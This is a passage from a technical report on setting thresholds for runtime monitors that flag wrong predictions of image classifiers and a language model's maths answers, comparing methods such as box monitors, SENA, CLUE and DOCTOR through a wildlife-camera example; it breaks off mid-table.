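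With the two bell curves used earlier, a 10% limit on misses gave a threshold of 0.72 and a false alarm rate of 24%. If even 14% of the apparent errors are really correct predictions, the same limit gives a threshold of 0.11 and the false alarm rate nearly doubles, to 46%. The true miss rate falls to 3%, which is lower than the ecologist asked for, but the ecologist has to review many more correct predictions.

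Experts make such mistakes too. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that radiologists err in 3–5% of their daily work and that two radiologists disagree in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks.

Software can search for wrong labels, but it easily confuses them with classifier errors. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) treats a label as wrong when a cross-validated classifier predicts a different one. Applied to the wildlife photographs, that rule would discard every labelled error needed to set the monitor's threshold. Chaudhry and colleagues instead use a likelihood ratio to compare how well an image's activations fit the labelled class and the alternative. This test is more refined, but a correctly labelled wallaby photograph could still fail it if its activations resemble those of a possum.

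Correctly labelled examples from rare classes are at particular risk of being flagged as errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with five wrong labels in each of two classes, one nine times as large as the other. The ten examples with the lowest trust scores from an ordinary detector all came from the small class. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies led the detector to flag examples from both classes. An ecologist who deleted flagged photographs without this correction might remove most of the evidence on rare animals.

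The wrong labels that remain after checking are likely to be those that confuse similar classes. Li, Fan and colleagues flag an image when the pattern of changes it would cause in the network fits another class better than its labelled class. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, this found 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from the wrong broad group, but only 28% of those that named a class from the right group. Wallabies and pademelons would be in the same group, and classifiers probably often confuse them too.

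Setting the cut-off for such a tool also requires some reliable labels. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) found that filtering brought no improvement when the data used to tune it contained the same kind of label noise. For a monitor, a second human opinion is often simpler. The prediction and the first label disagree on only about 68 of the 1,000 photographs, and a colleague could relabel those without seeing either.

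### How many errors are enough

Suppose a monitor misses a share m of all errors. The chance that it catches every one of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the monitor misses none of 127 errors, the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.3%. This holds even if the ecologist set the threshold at the lowest error score to catch all of them. But the bound applies only to errors of the same kind, and the 127 errors on the CIFAR-10 training set are not a sample of the errors the classifier makes in use.

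The next table gives the bound for other numbers of errors, including the case where the monitor misses one in ten.

| Labelled errors | Upper bound, none missed | Upper bound, one in ten missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11.7% |

In the wildlife example, the monitor missed 24 of 60 errors, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 53%. The false alarm rate, 47 of 940 or 5%, has a narrower interval of 3.7% to 6.6%. To collect 300 errors at an error rate of 6%, the ecologist would have to check about 5,000 photographs. The team that counted wallabies in Tasmania could have checked that many in a little over one person-day at the pace it reported. At an error rate of 0.5%, the ecologist would have to check 60,000 photographs to find 300 errors.

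Setting a separate threshold for each class makes the shortage of labelled errors worse. If the 127 errors were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have about 13, and the upper bound on its miss rate would rise to 21% even if the monitor missed none of them. For all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each would have to be about 33%. In practice, some classes will have plenty of errors and others hardly any, because errors concentrate in classes that are easily confused. Dadalto and colleagues found that most misclassified dogs in CIFAR-10 were taken for cats, and vice versa.

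Pooling the classes gives a tighter estimate of the average but can hide large differences between them. Say half the errors are false wallabies, with scores following N(3,1), and half are false possums, with scores following N(1,1). A shared threshold of 0.15 misses 10% of the errors overall, but 20% of the false possums and almost none of the false wallabies. A reasonable compromise is to set separate thresholds for classes with enough errors and pool the rest. Correct predictions are plentiful, so the ecologist could also replace each score with its rank among the correct predictions for the same class, then pool the errors on that common scale.

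*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which looks for false claims that two language models agree on, excludes any test group with fewer than 20 of these errors because AUROC is uninformative with so few. This rule removed one dataset from a comparison.

### When detectors trained on faults do better

In January 2026, Wheat and colleagues used simulated factory data to study how many labelled errors a detector needs in training. In the data, a ring or sphere of faults surrounds three clusters of healthy parts, and each part has either two or ten measurements. Training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 parts, with fault rates from 0.05% to 20%, and each test set had about 41,000 parts, half of them faulty. Because they knew the true distributions, they could calculate the best possible result. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even an ideal detector would miss 7.4% of the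 faults with two measurements and 15% with ten.

They compared 14 detectors. Six were trained only on healthy parts, and one of these scores a part by its distance to its nearest neighbours. Four were standard classifiers trained on healthy and faulty parts. The other four were varied semi-supervised detectors. One of them, XGBOD, feeds the scores of several detectors trained only on healthy parts into a classifier trained on both kinds of part.

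With up to 20 faulty examples, the healthy-only detectors were best in every setting. With two measurements, standard classifiers took a lasting lead at 40 to 50 faults, depending on the size of the training set. With ten measurements, semi-supervised detectors led from 40 faults onwards. Adding more healthy parts made little difference. This helps to explain why labelling 1% of the anomalies was enough to beat unsupervised methods in an earlier benchmark, cited in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), since 1% of a large dataset may be hundreds of examples.

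Compared with the nearest-neighbour detector, standard classifiers could lose much more with few faults than they gained with many. With five faults and two measurements, the AUROC of one of them, a support vector machine, ranged from 15.5% to 94.8% across simulations, while the nearest-neighbour detector's stayed between 97.4% and 98.4%. With 50 faults, the ranges were 97.6–98.7% and 98.1–98.5%, respectively. Cross-validation did not reliably reveal this risk. When Wheat and colleagues used it to pick the best detector with five faults, the detector's AUROC on the test data was up to 48 points lower than the cross-validation estimate. With 50 faults, the drop was at most about 4 points. Estimates of the miss rate were even less stable.

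The crossover will not always fall at 30 to 50 examples. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a supervised detector overtook unsupervised ones after five to seven recorded failures, but each failure can span many labelled time steps, so the counts are not comparable. The simulated faults were also deliberately hard to learn, with about 200 small clusters making up the ring or sphere. A monitor that already has a good score needs errors only to set a threshold on that one score. Fewer than 30 errors might be enough to improve the threshold, but its miss rate would remain very uncertain.

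## Monitors that store examples of right and wrong predictions

Several monitors store training examples, or a summary of them, and compare each new input with what they have stored. The classifier's errors on the training set are scarce but need no extra labelling. Some designers leave these errors out, some store them separately as examples of what to distrust, and one method sets its threshold from the distances between errors and correct predictions.

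### Boxes around correct predictions

Lukina and colleagues' monitor, which draws boxes around clusters of activation vectors, extends the design in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019). That paper describes normal behaviour by the range of values each neuron takes on correctly classified training images.

To build the wallaby part of such a monitor, the ecologist would run the trained classifier on its training photographs and keep the wallaby photographs that it classifies correctly. The program records each photograph's activation vector in a layer near the output. It then groups the vectors with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and adds clusters until another one would hardly improve the fit. It draws a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of each neuron in that cluster. When the classifier labels a new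 photograph as a wallaby, the monitor accepts the prediction if the activation vector falls inside any wallaby box and rejects it otherwise.

The edges of the boxes serve as implicit thresholds. With one neuron and one cluster, they are the neuron's lowest and highest values among the correct training predictions. This is normal-only calibration with a false alarm rate of zero on the training data.

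The false alarm rate on new images is higher. Suppose a box is built from n correct predictions, and a new correct prediction comes from the same distribution. On any one neuron, the chance that the new value is the highest or lowest is 2/(n + 1). With d neurons, the false alarm rate is at most 2d/(n + 1). For 6,000 images, this bound is 1.3% with 40 neurons and 17% with 512. Clustering raises the bound because each box is built from fewer images. The true rate may exceed the bound if the network's activations are more typical on its training images than on new ones.

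Henzinger and colleagues tested the method by training classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and treating the rest as new. When they enlarged the boxes to include test images of the known classes, the false alarms disappeared and the detection of new classes often barely changed. A dataset of German traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. They also calculated how much a box would have to grow to include each point outside it. On handwritten digits, with five of the ten classes known, growth of 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. The ecologist could use the required growth as a score and set a threshold on it from correct predictions alone or from both correct and wrong ones.

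Newer box monitors produce a score directly. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of an input's measurements fall outside each box for the predicted class and takes the lowest count, so an input inside any of these boxes scores zero. The score is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it could also rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and detectors of model errors often use the same techniques, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes in its work on finding the runway in images taken during landing.

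### Leaving the errors out

Henzinger and colleagues built their boxes from correct predictions only. They said in a footnote that this choice was not crucial for detecting new classes, but that leaving out misclassified images seemed to reduce misses. Guérin and colleagues tested the idea on classifier errors.

They built one box per class, without clustering, once from all the training images and once from only the correctly classified ones. They compared the two versions on the 54 combinations of dataset and network described earlier. Mean recall was 0.75 with all the training images and 0.77 with only the correct ones. Mean precision was 0.68 for both.

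Recall could not fall, because removing points from a set can shrink the box around it but never enlarge it. The smaller box therefore catches every error that the larger one caught, and also raises all of the larger one's false alarms. In the experiment, recall rose by two percentage points. Guérin and colleagues report a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ from a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction. Such a small p-value is unsurprising when the differences can only go one way, and it does not show that the gain is large.

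Mean precision is the same to two decimal places, but the same test found a statistically significant loss of precision with the smaller boxes (p = 0.0016). Guérin and colleagues conclude that the monitor catches more errors "without discarding additional valid predictions", which slightly overstates the result. If the averages described a single monitor facing 100 errors, it would catch 75 and raise about 35 false alarms when built from all the data, and catch 77 and raise about 36 when built from correct data. Rounding may hide one or two more false alarms. This is still a good trade-off for most users, and it requires nothing extra.

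There may be only about 13 training errors per class, but they can still matter because the edges of a box depend entirely on extreme values. A single outlier can stretch the box along many neurons at once. A threshold at the 95% point is much less sensitive. Suppose a class has 5,000 training images and the 13 misclassified ones have the highest scores. If the ecologist keeps them and sets the threshold to accept 95% of all the images, the monitor rejects 4.75% of the correct predictions instead of 5%. Excluding errors matters more on held-out data such as the ecologist's 1,000 photographs, where errors are more common.

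Clustering might also change the result for boxes, because an outlier would then stretch only its own cluster's box, or a few misclassified images might form a cluster with its own small box. Guérin and colleagues did not test this. Practice still varies, and Yahiaoui and colleagues describe removing misclassified or low-confidence images as an option.

Developers can leave a classifier's errors out of the stored examples and still use them to check the finished monitor, and skipping that check can cause problems. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) used only correct predictions both to build their monitors and to set the thresholds. They fitted a bell curve to each neuron's values and took the interval that should contain about 95% of them, so that outliers no longer determined the edges. The monitor counts how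 many neurons have values within their intervals and rejects the prediction if there are too few. The researchers chose the required number so that the monitor accepted 90% of the correct predictions on images they had not used to build it.

With three clusters per class, this monitor caught 22% of the classifier's errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 50% on ordinary traffic signs. Without clusters, it caught only 5% of the CIFAR-10 errors. Rejecting one prediction in ten at random would have caught about 10% at the same false alarm rate, so the unclustered monitor did worse than chance. Developers could not have discovered this from correct predictions alone, but testing the monitor on even a few dozen labelled errors would have shown it.

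### Storing errors in their own boxes

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, argue that a monitor that ignores errors discards useful information. For each class, they draw one set of boxes around the activation vectors of correct predictions and another around those of wrong predictions. They group errors by predicted class. If the classifier mistakes a possum for a wallaby, for example, the possum's activation vector is used to build the wallaby error boxes, which the monitor checks whenever the classifier predicts a wallaby.

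The monitor can return three verdicts:

- **Accept**, if the new vector lies in a correct box and in no error box.
- **Uncertain**, if it lies in both a correct box and an error box.
- **Reject**, if it lies outside every correct box.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two neurons in the monitored layer. The classifier assigns six training inputs to class 1. Four of them do belong to class 1, and their activation vectors are (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The other two, with vectors (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), belong to class 2.

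A single box around the four correct points runs from 0.078 to 0.79 on the first neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 on the second. The error box, which runs from 0.289 to 0.389 on the first neuron and from 0.281 to 0.381 on the second, lies inside that box. Clustering separates the correct points into a low pair and a high pair. Each pair gets its own small box, and the error box falls in the gap between the two.

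The next table shows what happens to three new inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1. The first and last come from Wu and colleagues, and the middle one, which lies inside the error box, is added here.

| Activation vector | One correct box | One correct box and the error box | Two correct boxes | Two correct boxes and the error box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
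| (0.34, 0.33) | Accept | Uncertain | Reject | Reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The error box changes only the verdict on the middle input, and only when there is a single large correct box. Two smaller correct boxes reject that input even without the error box. They also reject the input at (0.58, 0.56), which is outside the error box.

In general, an error box can only turn some accepted predictions into uncertain ones, because the monitor already rejects everything outside the correct boxes. If the ecologist reviews uncertain photographs as well as rejected ones, adding error boxes may increase recall and false alarms but cannot reduce either. If the two sets of boxes do not overlap, the error boxes do not affect any verdict.

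Error boxes built from few errors will probably also miss many new ones, because a box contains a new error only if the value of every neuron falls within its range. Suppose a box is built from 14 errors. For a new error from the same distribution, the value of any one neuron has a 13/15, or 87%, chance of falling within the range of the others. If ten neurons varied independently, the box would contain only 24% of new errors. With 40 neurons, it would contain 0.3%. Neurons in a real network are correlated, so the real figures should be higher, but dividing the errors into clusters makes the boxes smaller.

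### Errors as a guide to the size of the boxes

The errors may be more useful while the designer is building the monitor. An overlap between correct boxes and error boxes can mean that the boxes are too coarse, as in the example with one large box. It can also mean that the network mixes right and wrong predictions in that layer, so redrawing the boxes will not help much. Wu and colleagues suggest making the clusters smaller and checking whether the uncertain verdicts disappear.

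Wu and colleagues also measure how much empty space the clustering has removed. They divide each side of the large box into as many equal parts as there are points (the "resolution" in the paper's title) and calculate the share of the resulting cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the example, four correct points give a grid of 16 cells, and the two small boxes touch two of them, or 12.5%. With many neurons there are too many cells to check one by one, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on this share from the sizes of the boxes and their pairwise overlaps.

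When choosing the cluster size, the designer has to check the false alarm rate on correct predictions as well as the overlap. Giving every correct training point its own box would always eliminate the overlap, but Wu and colleagues warn that the monitor would then reject almost every new input.

Their main test used a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy was 99.76% on the training images and 99.24% on the test images. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. They ran the monitors on 10,000 digits and on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier can only get wrong.

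Few correct predictions triggered a false alarm, but the monitors missed many of the inputs they should have rejected, mostly because the boxes were too large. Smaller clusters greatly reduced the misses. In most cases there were no uncertain verdicts, or they disappeared when the clusters were small enough, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these clusters may have contained only one point. The best setting differed between classes, and for digits 3, 5, 6 and 9 the setting made no difference. The output layer worked best on MNIST, but a layer further from the output usually did better in a repeat of the experiment with a clothing classifier.

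These results provide little evidence about the value of storing errors, because the stored errors, about 144 in total, were all misread digits. At 99.24% accuracy, the classifier would have misread about 76 of the 10,000 digits in the test, so more than 99% of the wrong predictions there were on clothing.

The performance measures also don't depend on the error boxes. Wu and colleagues count a wrong prediction as caught only if the monitor rejects it, and as missed if the verdict is uncertain. Rejection depends only on the correct boxes, so any given monitor would have the same precision and recall if it had stored no errors. The reported improvement in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, came from choosing a separate cluster size for each class. The comparison favors separate sizes by design, because the available combinations include using the same size for every class.

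### How SENA sets a threshold from errors

Boxes give a yes-or-no answer for each set of errors. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA* (2023), instead turned the errors into a numerical threshold. The name stands for similarity-based error-checking of neural activations. The method builds a separate monitor for each class in four steps:

1. It runs the classifier on all training images whose true label is the class in question, and records their activation vectors in the last layer before the output. It separates the images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong.
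2. It estimates how densely the correct vectors are packed around each point, using a smoothed density estimate. It keeps the vectors in the densest regions, about 10% of the data, as representatives. This saves memory and removes outliers. It keeps all the errors, because there are so few.
3. It calculates the distance between every pair of representatives, and the distance from every representative to every error.
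4. It finds where the two sets of distances overlap, and sets the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the overlap.

The overlap contains all distances, from either set, that are greater than the smallest distance to an error and less than the largest distance between representatives. If a class has no training errors, the threshold is the largest distance between representatives.

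When the classifier predicts a class, the monitor for that class calculates a score, which is the average distance from the new activation vector to all the representatives. The monitor rejects the prediction if the score exceeds the threshold.

In an invented example, the distances between representatives are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the distances to errors are 2.2, 2.8, 3.2, 4 and 4.5. The two sets overlap between 2.2 and 3.5, and the values inside that range are 2.5 and 3 from the first set and 2.8 and 3.2 from the second. The threshold is the mean of these four values, 2.875, plus their standard deviation, 0.259, which is about 3.13. Without any errors, the threshold would have been 3.5, so storing the errors makes the monitor stricter.

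The rule is automatic, but it is not designed to achieve any particular false alarm rate, miss rate or overall loss. The ecologist cannot specify that a missed error is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review.

The resulting threshold can also depend heavily on the single error closest to the representatives. A class with 500 representatives and 13 errors has 124,750 distances between representatives and only 6,500 between representatives and errors, so the errors may contribute little to the mean and standard deviation. They affect the threshold mainly through the smallest distance to an error, which determines where the overlap begins. In the small example, adding one distance of 0.9 to an error would widen the overlap and lower the threshold from 3.13 to 2.98. A mislabeled image could easily have this effect.

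### SENA's results against Outside-the-Box

Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 experiments with classifiers for CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers and handwritten digits. In 16, the unfamiliar inputs belonged to new classes. In another 16, they were the usual test images with changes such as blurring, rotation or extra contrast. The last six used adversarial attacks. Each monitor had to catch wrong predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

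They compared SENA with Outside-the-Box and three scores based on the classifier's output, including maximum softmax probability. They measured each monitor by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its rejections and the classifier's errors. The MCC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The table gives the published average rank among the five monitors, where 1 is best. The mean MCC and the number of wins come from the published scores of the individual experiments.

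| Test inputs | Experiments | Average rank, Outside-the-Box | Average rank, SENA | Mean MCC, Outside-the-Box | Mean MCC, SENA | SENA scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 8 times |
| Altered images | 16 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 5 times |
| Attacks | 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 3 times |

The published ranks do not quite match the individual scores. Ranks recalculated from those scores are 1.5 for Outside-the-Box and 1.6 for SENA on new classes, 2.0 and 3.0 on altered images, and 1.75 and 1.5 on attacks. The two monitors keep their published order on altered images and attacks, but SENA trails by slightly more on altered images.

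SENA's advantage on attacks comes from one experiment, on attacked CIFAR-10 images, where it scored 0.68 and Outside-the-Box scored 0.20. Outside-the-Box averaged slightly higher over the other five attack experiments. SENA's deficit on altered images comes entirely from the house numbers, where its mean MCC was 0.42, against 0.57 for Outside-the-Box. The two scored almost the same on altered CIFAR-10 images. Overall, Outside-the-Box scored higher in 22 of the 38 experiments, although its standard version stores no errors.

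Ferreira and colleagues set the other three monitors' thresholds using both correct and wrong predictions on the training set, choosing the value with the highest MCC. This is two-sided calibration with training errors. On new classes and attacks, all three did much worse than either of the monitors that use activations. On altered images the gap was smaller, and two of the three had about the same average rank as SENA. These results show that using labelled errors to set a threshold does not guarantee a good monitor, but they cannot show that the training errors caused the poor performance, because the monitors' scores differ as well as their thresholds.

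### Do SENA's stored errors help?

Ferreira and colleagues list the advantage of using both correct and wrong predictions among their main findings, but their experiments do not establish it because they did not test a version of SENA without the errors. SENA differs from Outside-the-Box in how it selects examples, measures distance and sets the threshold, and any of these could explain a difference in performance. A direct test would keep the representatives and the average distance, and change only the threshold.

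The errors that a SENA monitor stores also differ from the errors it has to catch. SENA files an error under the image's true class, but chooses a monitor by the predicted class. The wallaby monitor, for example, stores photographs of wallabies that the classifier called possums. In use, it only checks photographs that the classifier has called wallabies, so the errors it has to catch are possums and other animals mistaken for wallabies. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by filing errors under the predicted class.

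SENA records activations in the last layer before the output, and the classifier computes its prediction from those activations alone. Every error stored in the wallaby monitor therefore lies in a region where the classifier predicts some other class. No photograph that reaches the wallaby monitor can lie there, because the classifier has already labelled it a wallaby. The stored errors may still give a rough idea of how far an unusual wallaby's activations can be from those of other wallabies, but they are not examples of the mistakes this monitor has to detect.

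The difference could be large if the classifier confuses animals mostly in one direction. Suppose it often mistakes pademelons for wallabies but almost never does the reverse. The wallaby monitor, which needs to be strict, would store hardly any errors and might fall back on the largest distance between representatives. The pademelon monitor would store many errors and could become stricter, although most pademelon predictions are right.

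SENA's threshold and score are also different quantities. The threshold comes from distances between pairs of activations, while the score is an average over many distances, which varies much less. If the correct activations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the largest distance between two of them is 1. But the average distance from any one of them to the rest is at most 0.5, and for one in the middle it is 0.25. With a threshold of 1, the monitor would accept any new activation from −0.5 to 1.5, twice the width of the correct range. The 95th percentile of the correct activations' average distances is about 0.48, and a threshold set there would accept only activations from 0.025 to 0.975.

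When errors lower SENA's threshold, they may only be correcting a starting threshold that was much too loose. Ordinary calibration on correct predictions alone would also correct it, by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the average distances for held-out correct predictions. However, the choice of representatives may make the threshold too strict for ordinary inputs, because it uses distances between the densest 10% of points, which lie closer together than correct predictions generally do. Ferreira and colleagues did find that SENA and Outside-the-Box raised many false alarms on altered images. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without measuring the averages directly.

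SENA could be changed to avoid both problems. The ecologist would file each error under the predicted class, score held-out correct and wrong predictions by their average distance to the representatives, and choose a threshold from the two sets of scores. This would be ordinary two-sided calibration of a distance score. The ecologist could then compare this threshold with one set at the 95% point of the correct scores to see whether using the errors had improved it.

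### Stored successes and failures in a language model

Language models can supply far more labelled errors when a program can check their answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, built a monitor for mathematical reasoning this way. They had each model attempt problems from past mathematics competitions 32 times, checked the answers automatically, and randomly selected 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions. This provides plenty of errors, although the examples are not all independent because many of the solutions answer the same problems.

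For each solution, the monitor takes the model's activation vectors in every layer when the model finishes reasoning and subtracts the vectors from just before it started. Averaging these changes over the correct solutions gives a success centre, and averaging them over the wrong ones gives a failure centre. The monitor accepts a new solution if its activation change is closer to the success centre than to the failure centre.

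Storing failures changes the shape of the accepted region. A monitor with only a success centre would reject any solution far from it. A monitor that also has a failure centre accepts any solution that is even slightly closer to the success centre than to the failure centre, including one that is far from both.

The monitor's score is the distance to the success centre minus the distance to the failure centre, and its threshold is fixed at zero. With this threshold, the false alarm rate varies between models. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the monitor caught 87% of the wrong solutions from a small model, Nemotron-1.5B, with a false alarm rate of 27%. For a stronger model, Polaris-4B, it caught 51%, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Setting the threshold from labelled solutions instead would let the user choose the balance between catching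 wrong solutions and raising false alarms.

The accuracy figures also depend on how often the model is right. The monitor judged 81% of solutions correctly for each model. Nemotron-1.5B was right 45% of the time, so rejecting every solution would have been only 55% accurate. Polaris-4B was right 79% of the time, so accepting every solution would have done almost as well as the monitor. The monitor's accuracy was only about 60% on questions from law, finance, physics and other subjects, with new centres built from questions of the same kind.

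Liang and colleagues also used the stored examples to choose among 64 solutions to the same problem. They ranked the solutions by distance to the success centre, without using the failure centre, and took a majority vote among the closest 16. For Nemotron-1.5B on the 2024 problems, this vote was 70% accurate, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64. Liang and colleagues do not report how well the accept-or-reject monitor would work with only the success centre, so it is unknown how much its 10,000 stored failures contribute.

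## Training a model to recognise errors

CLUE's accept-or-reject rule does not show how likely a solution is to be wrong. A monitor that gave this probability would be more useful, because the ecologist could compare the probability directly with the threshold, which is 1 in 11 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Labelled errors make it possible to estimate the probability.

### From a score to a probability of error

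The simplest method keeps the monitor's existing score. The ecologist fits one curve to the scores of correct predictions and another to the scores of labelled errors, then divides the second by the first to get the likelihood ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s). Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, use Bayes' rule to relate this ratio to the odds of an error:

odds of an error at score s = [f₁(s)/f₀(s)] × π/(1 − π),

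where π is the classifier's error rate. In the running example with two bell curves, the ratio is e^(2s − 2) and the error rate is 5%, so π/(1 − π) is 1/19. At a score of 1.32 the ratio is 1.9, which gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of 1 in 11. This is the threshold that the cost rule gave earlier.

Logistic regression skips the two curves and estimates the odds directly. It assumes that

ln(odds of an error) = a + bs

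and chooses the a and b that make the observed right and wrong predictions most likely. With plenty of data from the two bell curves, it would find b = 2 and a = −4.94. The threshold is the score at which the odds equal C_FA/C_M:

s = [ln(C_FA/C_M) − a]/b = (−2.30 + 4.94)/2 = 1.32.

Software for logistic regression usually rejects at a probability of 50%, which here means a score of 2.47. This threshold is best when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. When a miss counts as ten false alarms, the threshold's errors add up to the equivalent of 347 false alarms per 1,000 predictions instead of 213.

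The logistic model treats the log odds as a straight line in the score s, which is exactly right if the scores of errors and correct predictions follow bell curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, the log odds also contain a term in s². In the earlier example, errors had the same mean score as correct predictions but twice the standard deviation. A logistic regression on s alone would give a slope of zero there, making the score look useless. Adding s² as a second input would recover both cut-offs.

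Fitting two separate curves handles unequal spreads automatically, but it can produce absurd results at extreme scores. Suppose the errors really have a standard deviation of 1, but a small sample gives 0.8. The fitted ratio then rises until the score reaches about 5.6 and falls after that. Under the cost rule, the monitor would accept every prediction that scores above 9.8. Distance scores have no upper limit, so a very strange photograph could score that high. A logistic regression with a positive slope can't produce this reversal, so it is safer unless there are enough errors to show a real bend in the ratio.

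### Correcting for resampled errors

People who train a model on rare errors often balance the data first, by copying errors, discarding correct predictions or giving errors more weight. If errors make up a share q of the balanced data, the model learns odds that are too high, and the correction is

true odds = fitted odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [q/(1 − q)].

If the training data has equal numbers of right and wrong predictions but the true error rate is 5%, the fitted odds of an error are 19 times too high. A photograph with a fitted error probability of 50% has only a 5% chance of being misclassified, and the 1 in 11 limit corresponds to a fitted probability of 66%. An ecologist who applied 1 in 11 to the fitted probabilities would get a threshold of −0.15, which, as shown earlier, is worse than having no monitor. For logistic regression, the correction is to subtract ln 19, or 2.94, from the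 intercept a and leave the slope unchanged.

The correction assumes that the balanced data contains a random sample of each group. If the ecologist had kept only the most striking errors, their scores would follow a different curve and changing a would not help. Duplicating the errors adds no information, so uncertainty estimates that count the copies as separate examples will be too small. With only one score, there is little reason to balance the data, since a logistic regression can use the 940 correct and 60 wrong predictions as they are.

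### Learning a new score

None of this changes how the photographs rank from most to least suspect, as long as the odds rise with the score. Changing the ranking requires information that the old score lacks. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to learn a new score, most of which used labelled errors.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* adds a network called ConfidNet to a classifier. ConfidNet takes the activations from the layer before the classifier's output and passes them through five more layers. It is trained to predict the true-class probability, which is the softmax probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. When the classifier is right, this equals the maximum softmax probability. If the classifier assigns a pademelon a probability of 0.6 of being a wallaby and 0.4 of being a pademelon, the maximum is 0.6 but the target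 is 0.4. A target above 1/2 guarantees that the classifier's prediction is correct, and a target below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees that it is wrong.

ConfidNet's target separates right from wrong predictions almost perfectly, but only because it depends on the true label. In use, ConfidNet has to estimate the target from an image that the classifier may already have got wrong. When trained on the classifier's own training set, ConfidNet had an AUROC 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than maximum softmax probability in six tests, for example 92.1% compared with 91.5% on CIFAR-10. Precision averaged over all levels of recall improved more, from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network on handwritten digits.

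Part of the gain came from using a graded target. When the researchers trained ConfidNet to label predictions only as right or wrong, its average precision on CIFAR-10 was 48.0%. They suggest that the graded target carries more information when errors are scarce. A yes-or-no label doesn't show that a correct prediction with a probability of 0.55 was almost an error.

Granese and colleagues thought that a good classifier would rarely make enough errors to train a detector, so they designed DOCTOR to work without them. It adds up the squares of the softmax probabilities and treats a prediction as suspect if the sum is low. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.66, while 0.8, 0.2 and 0 give 0.68, so DOCTOR rates the first prediction as slightly more suspect even though both have the same maximum. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 94.0%, against 93.8% for maximum softmax probability. It reached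 95.2% when the researchers also nudged each image in a direction chosen to separate right from wrong predictions. They had tried 264 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported those that worked well on average, so labelled errors influenced this result.

Some of the reported differences in AUROC cannot come from how the methods rank predictions. A second version of DOCTOR uses only the maximum softmax probability, rewritten as odds, so it must put predictions in the same order as the softmax score and have the same AUROC. Yet the published figures on CIFAR-10 are 68.5% for this version and 93.8% for softmax. On a set of Amazon fashion reviews, both versions of DOCTOR scored 89.7% and softmax scored 87.4%. The gap probably comes from the thresholds the researchers used to trace each curve, so the apparent gain on these reviews is not good evidence for DOCTOR.

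In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a separate network as a monitor that takes the image itself as input. They set aside 17% of the training images for a clothing classifier and 20% for a traffic-sign classifier, ran the finished classifiers on them, and calculated the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true class. The monitor learned to recognise images whose loss was above a limit. A limit just below 0.69, the loss when p is one half, should separate errors from most correct predictions, but the monitor did not learn this distinction well. The researchers therefore lowered the limit to 0.1 for clothing (p = 0.905) and 0.005 for traffic signs (p = 0.995).

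Lowering the loss limit gave the monitor more examples but changed what it learned to detect. Of the 10,000 clothing images in the test, 3,153 had a loss above 0.1, and the classifier labelled about 62% of those correctly. The next table compares the monitor with a threshold on maximum softmax probability, at settings that leave similar numbers of errors undetected. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published shares of correct predictions that remained.

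| Test | Errors caught, monitor | False alarm rate, monitor | Errors caught, softmax | False alarm rate, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
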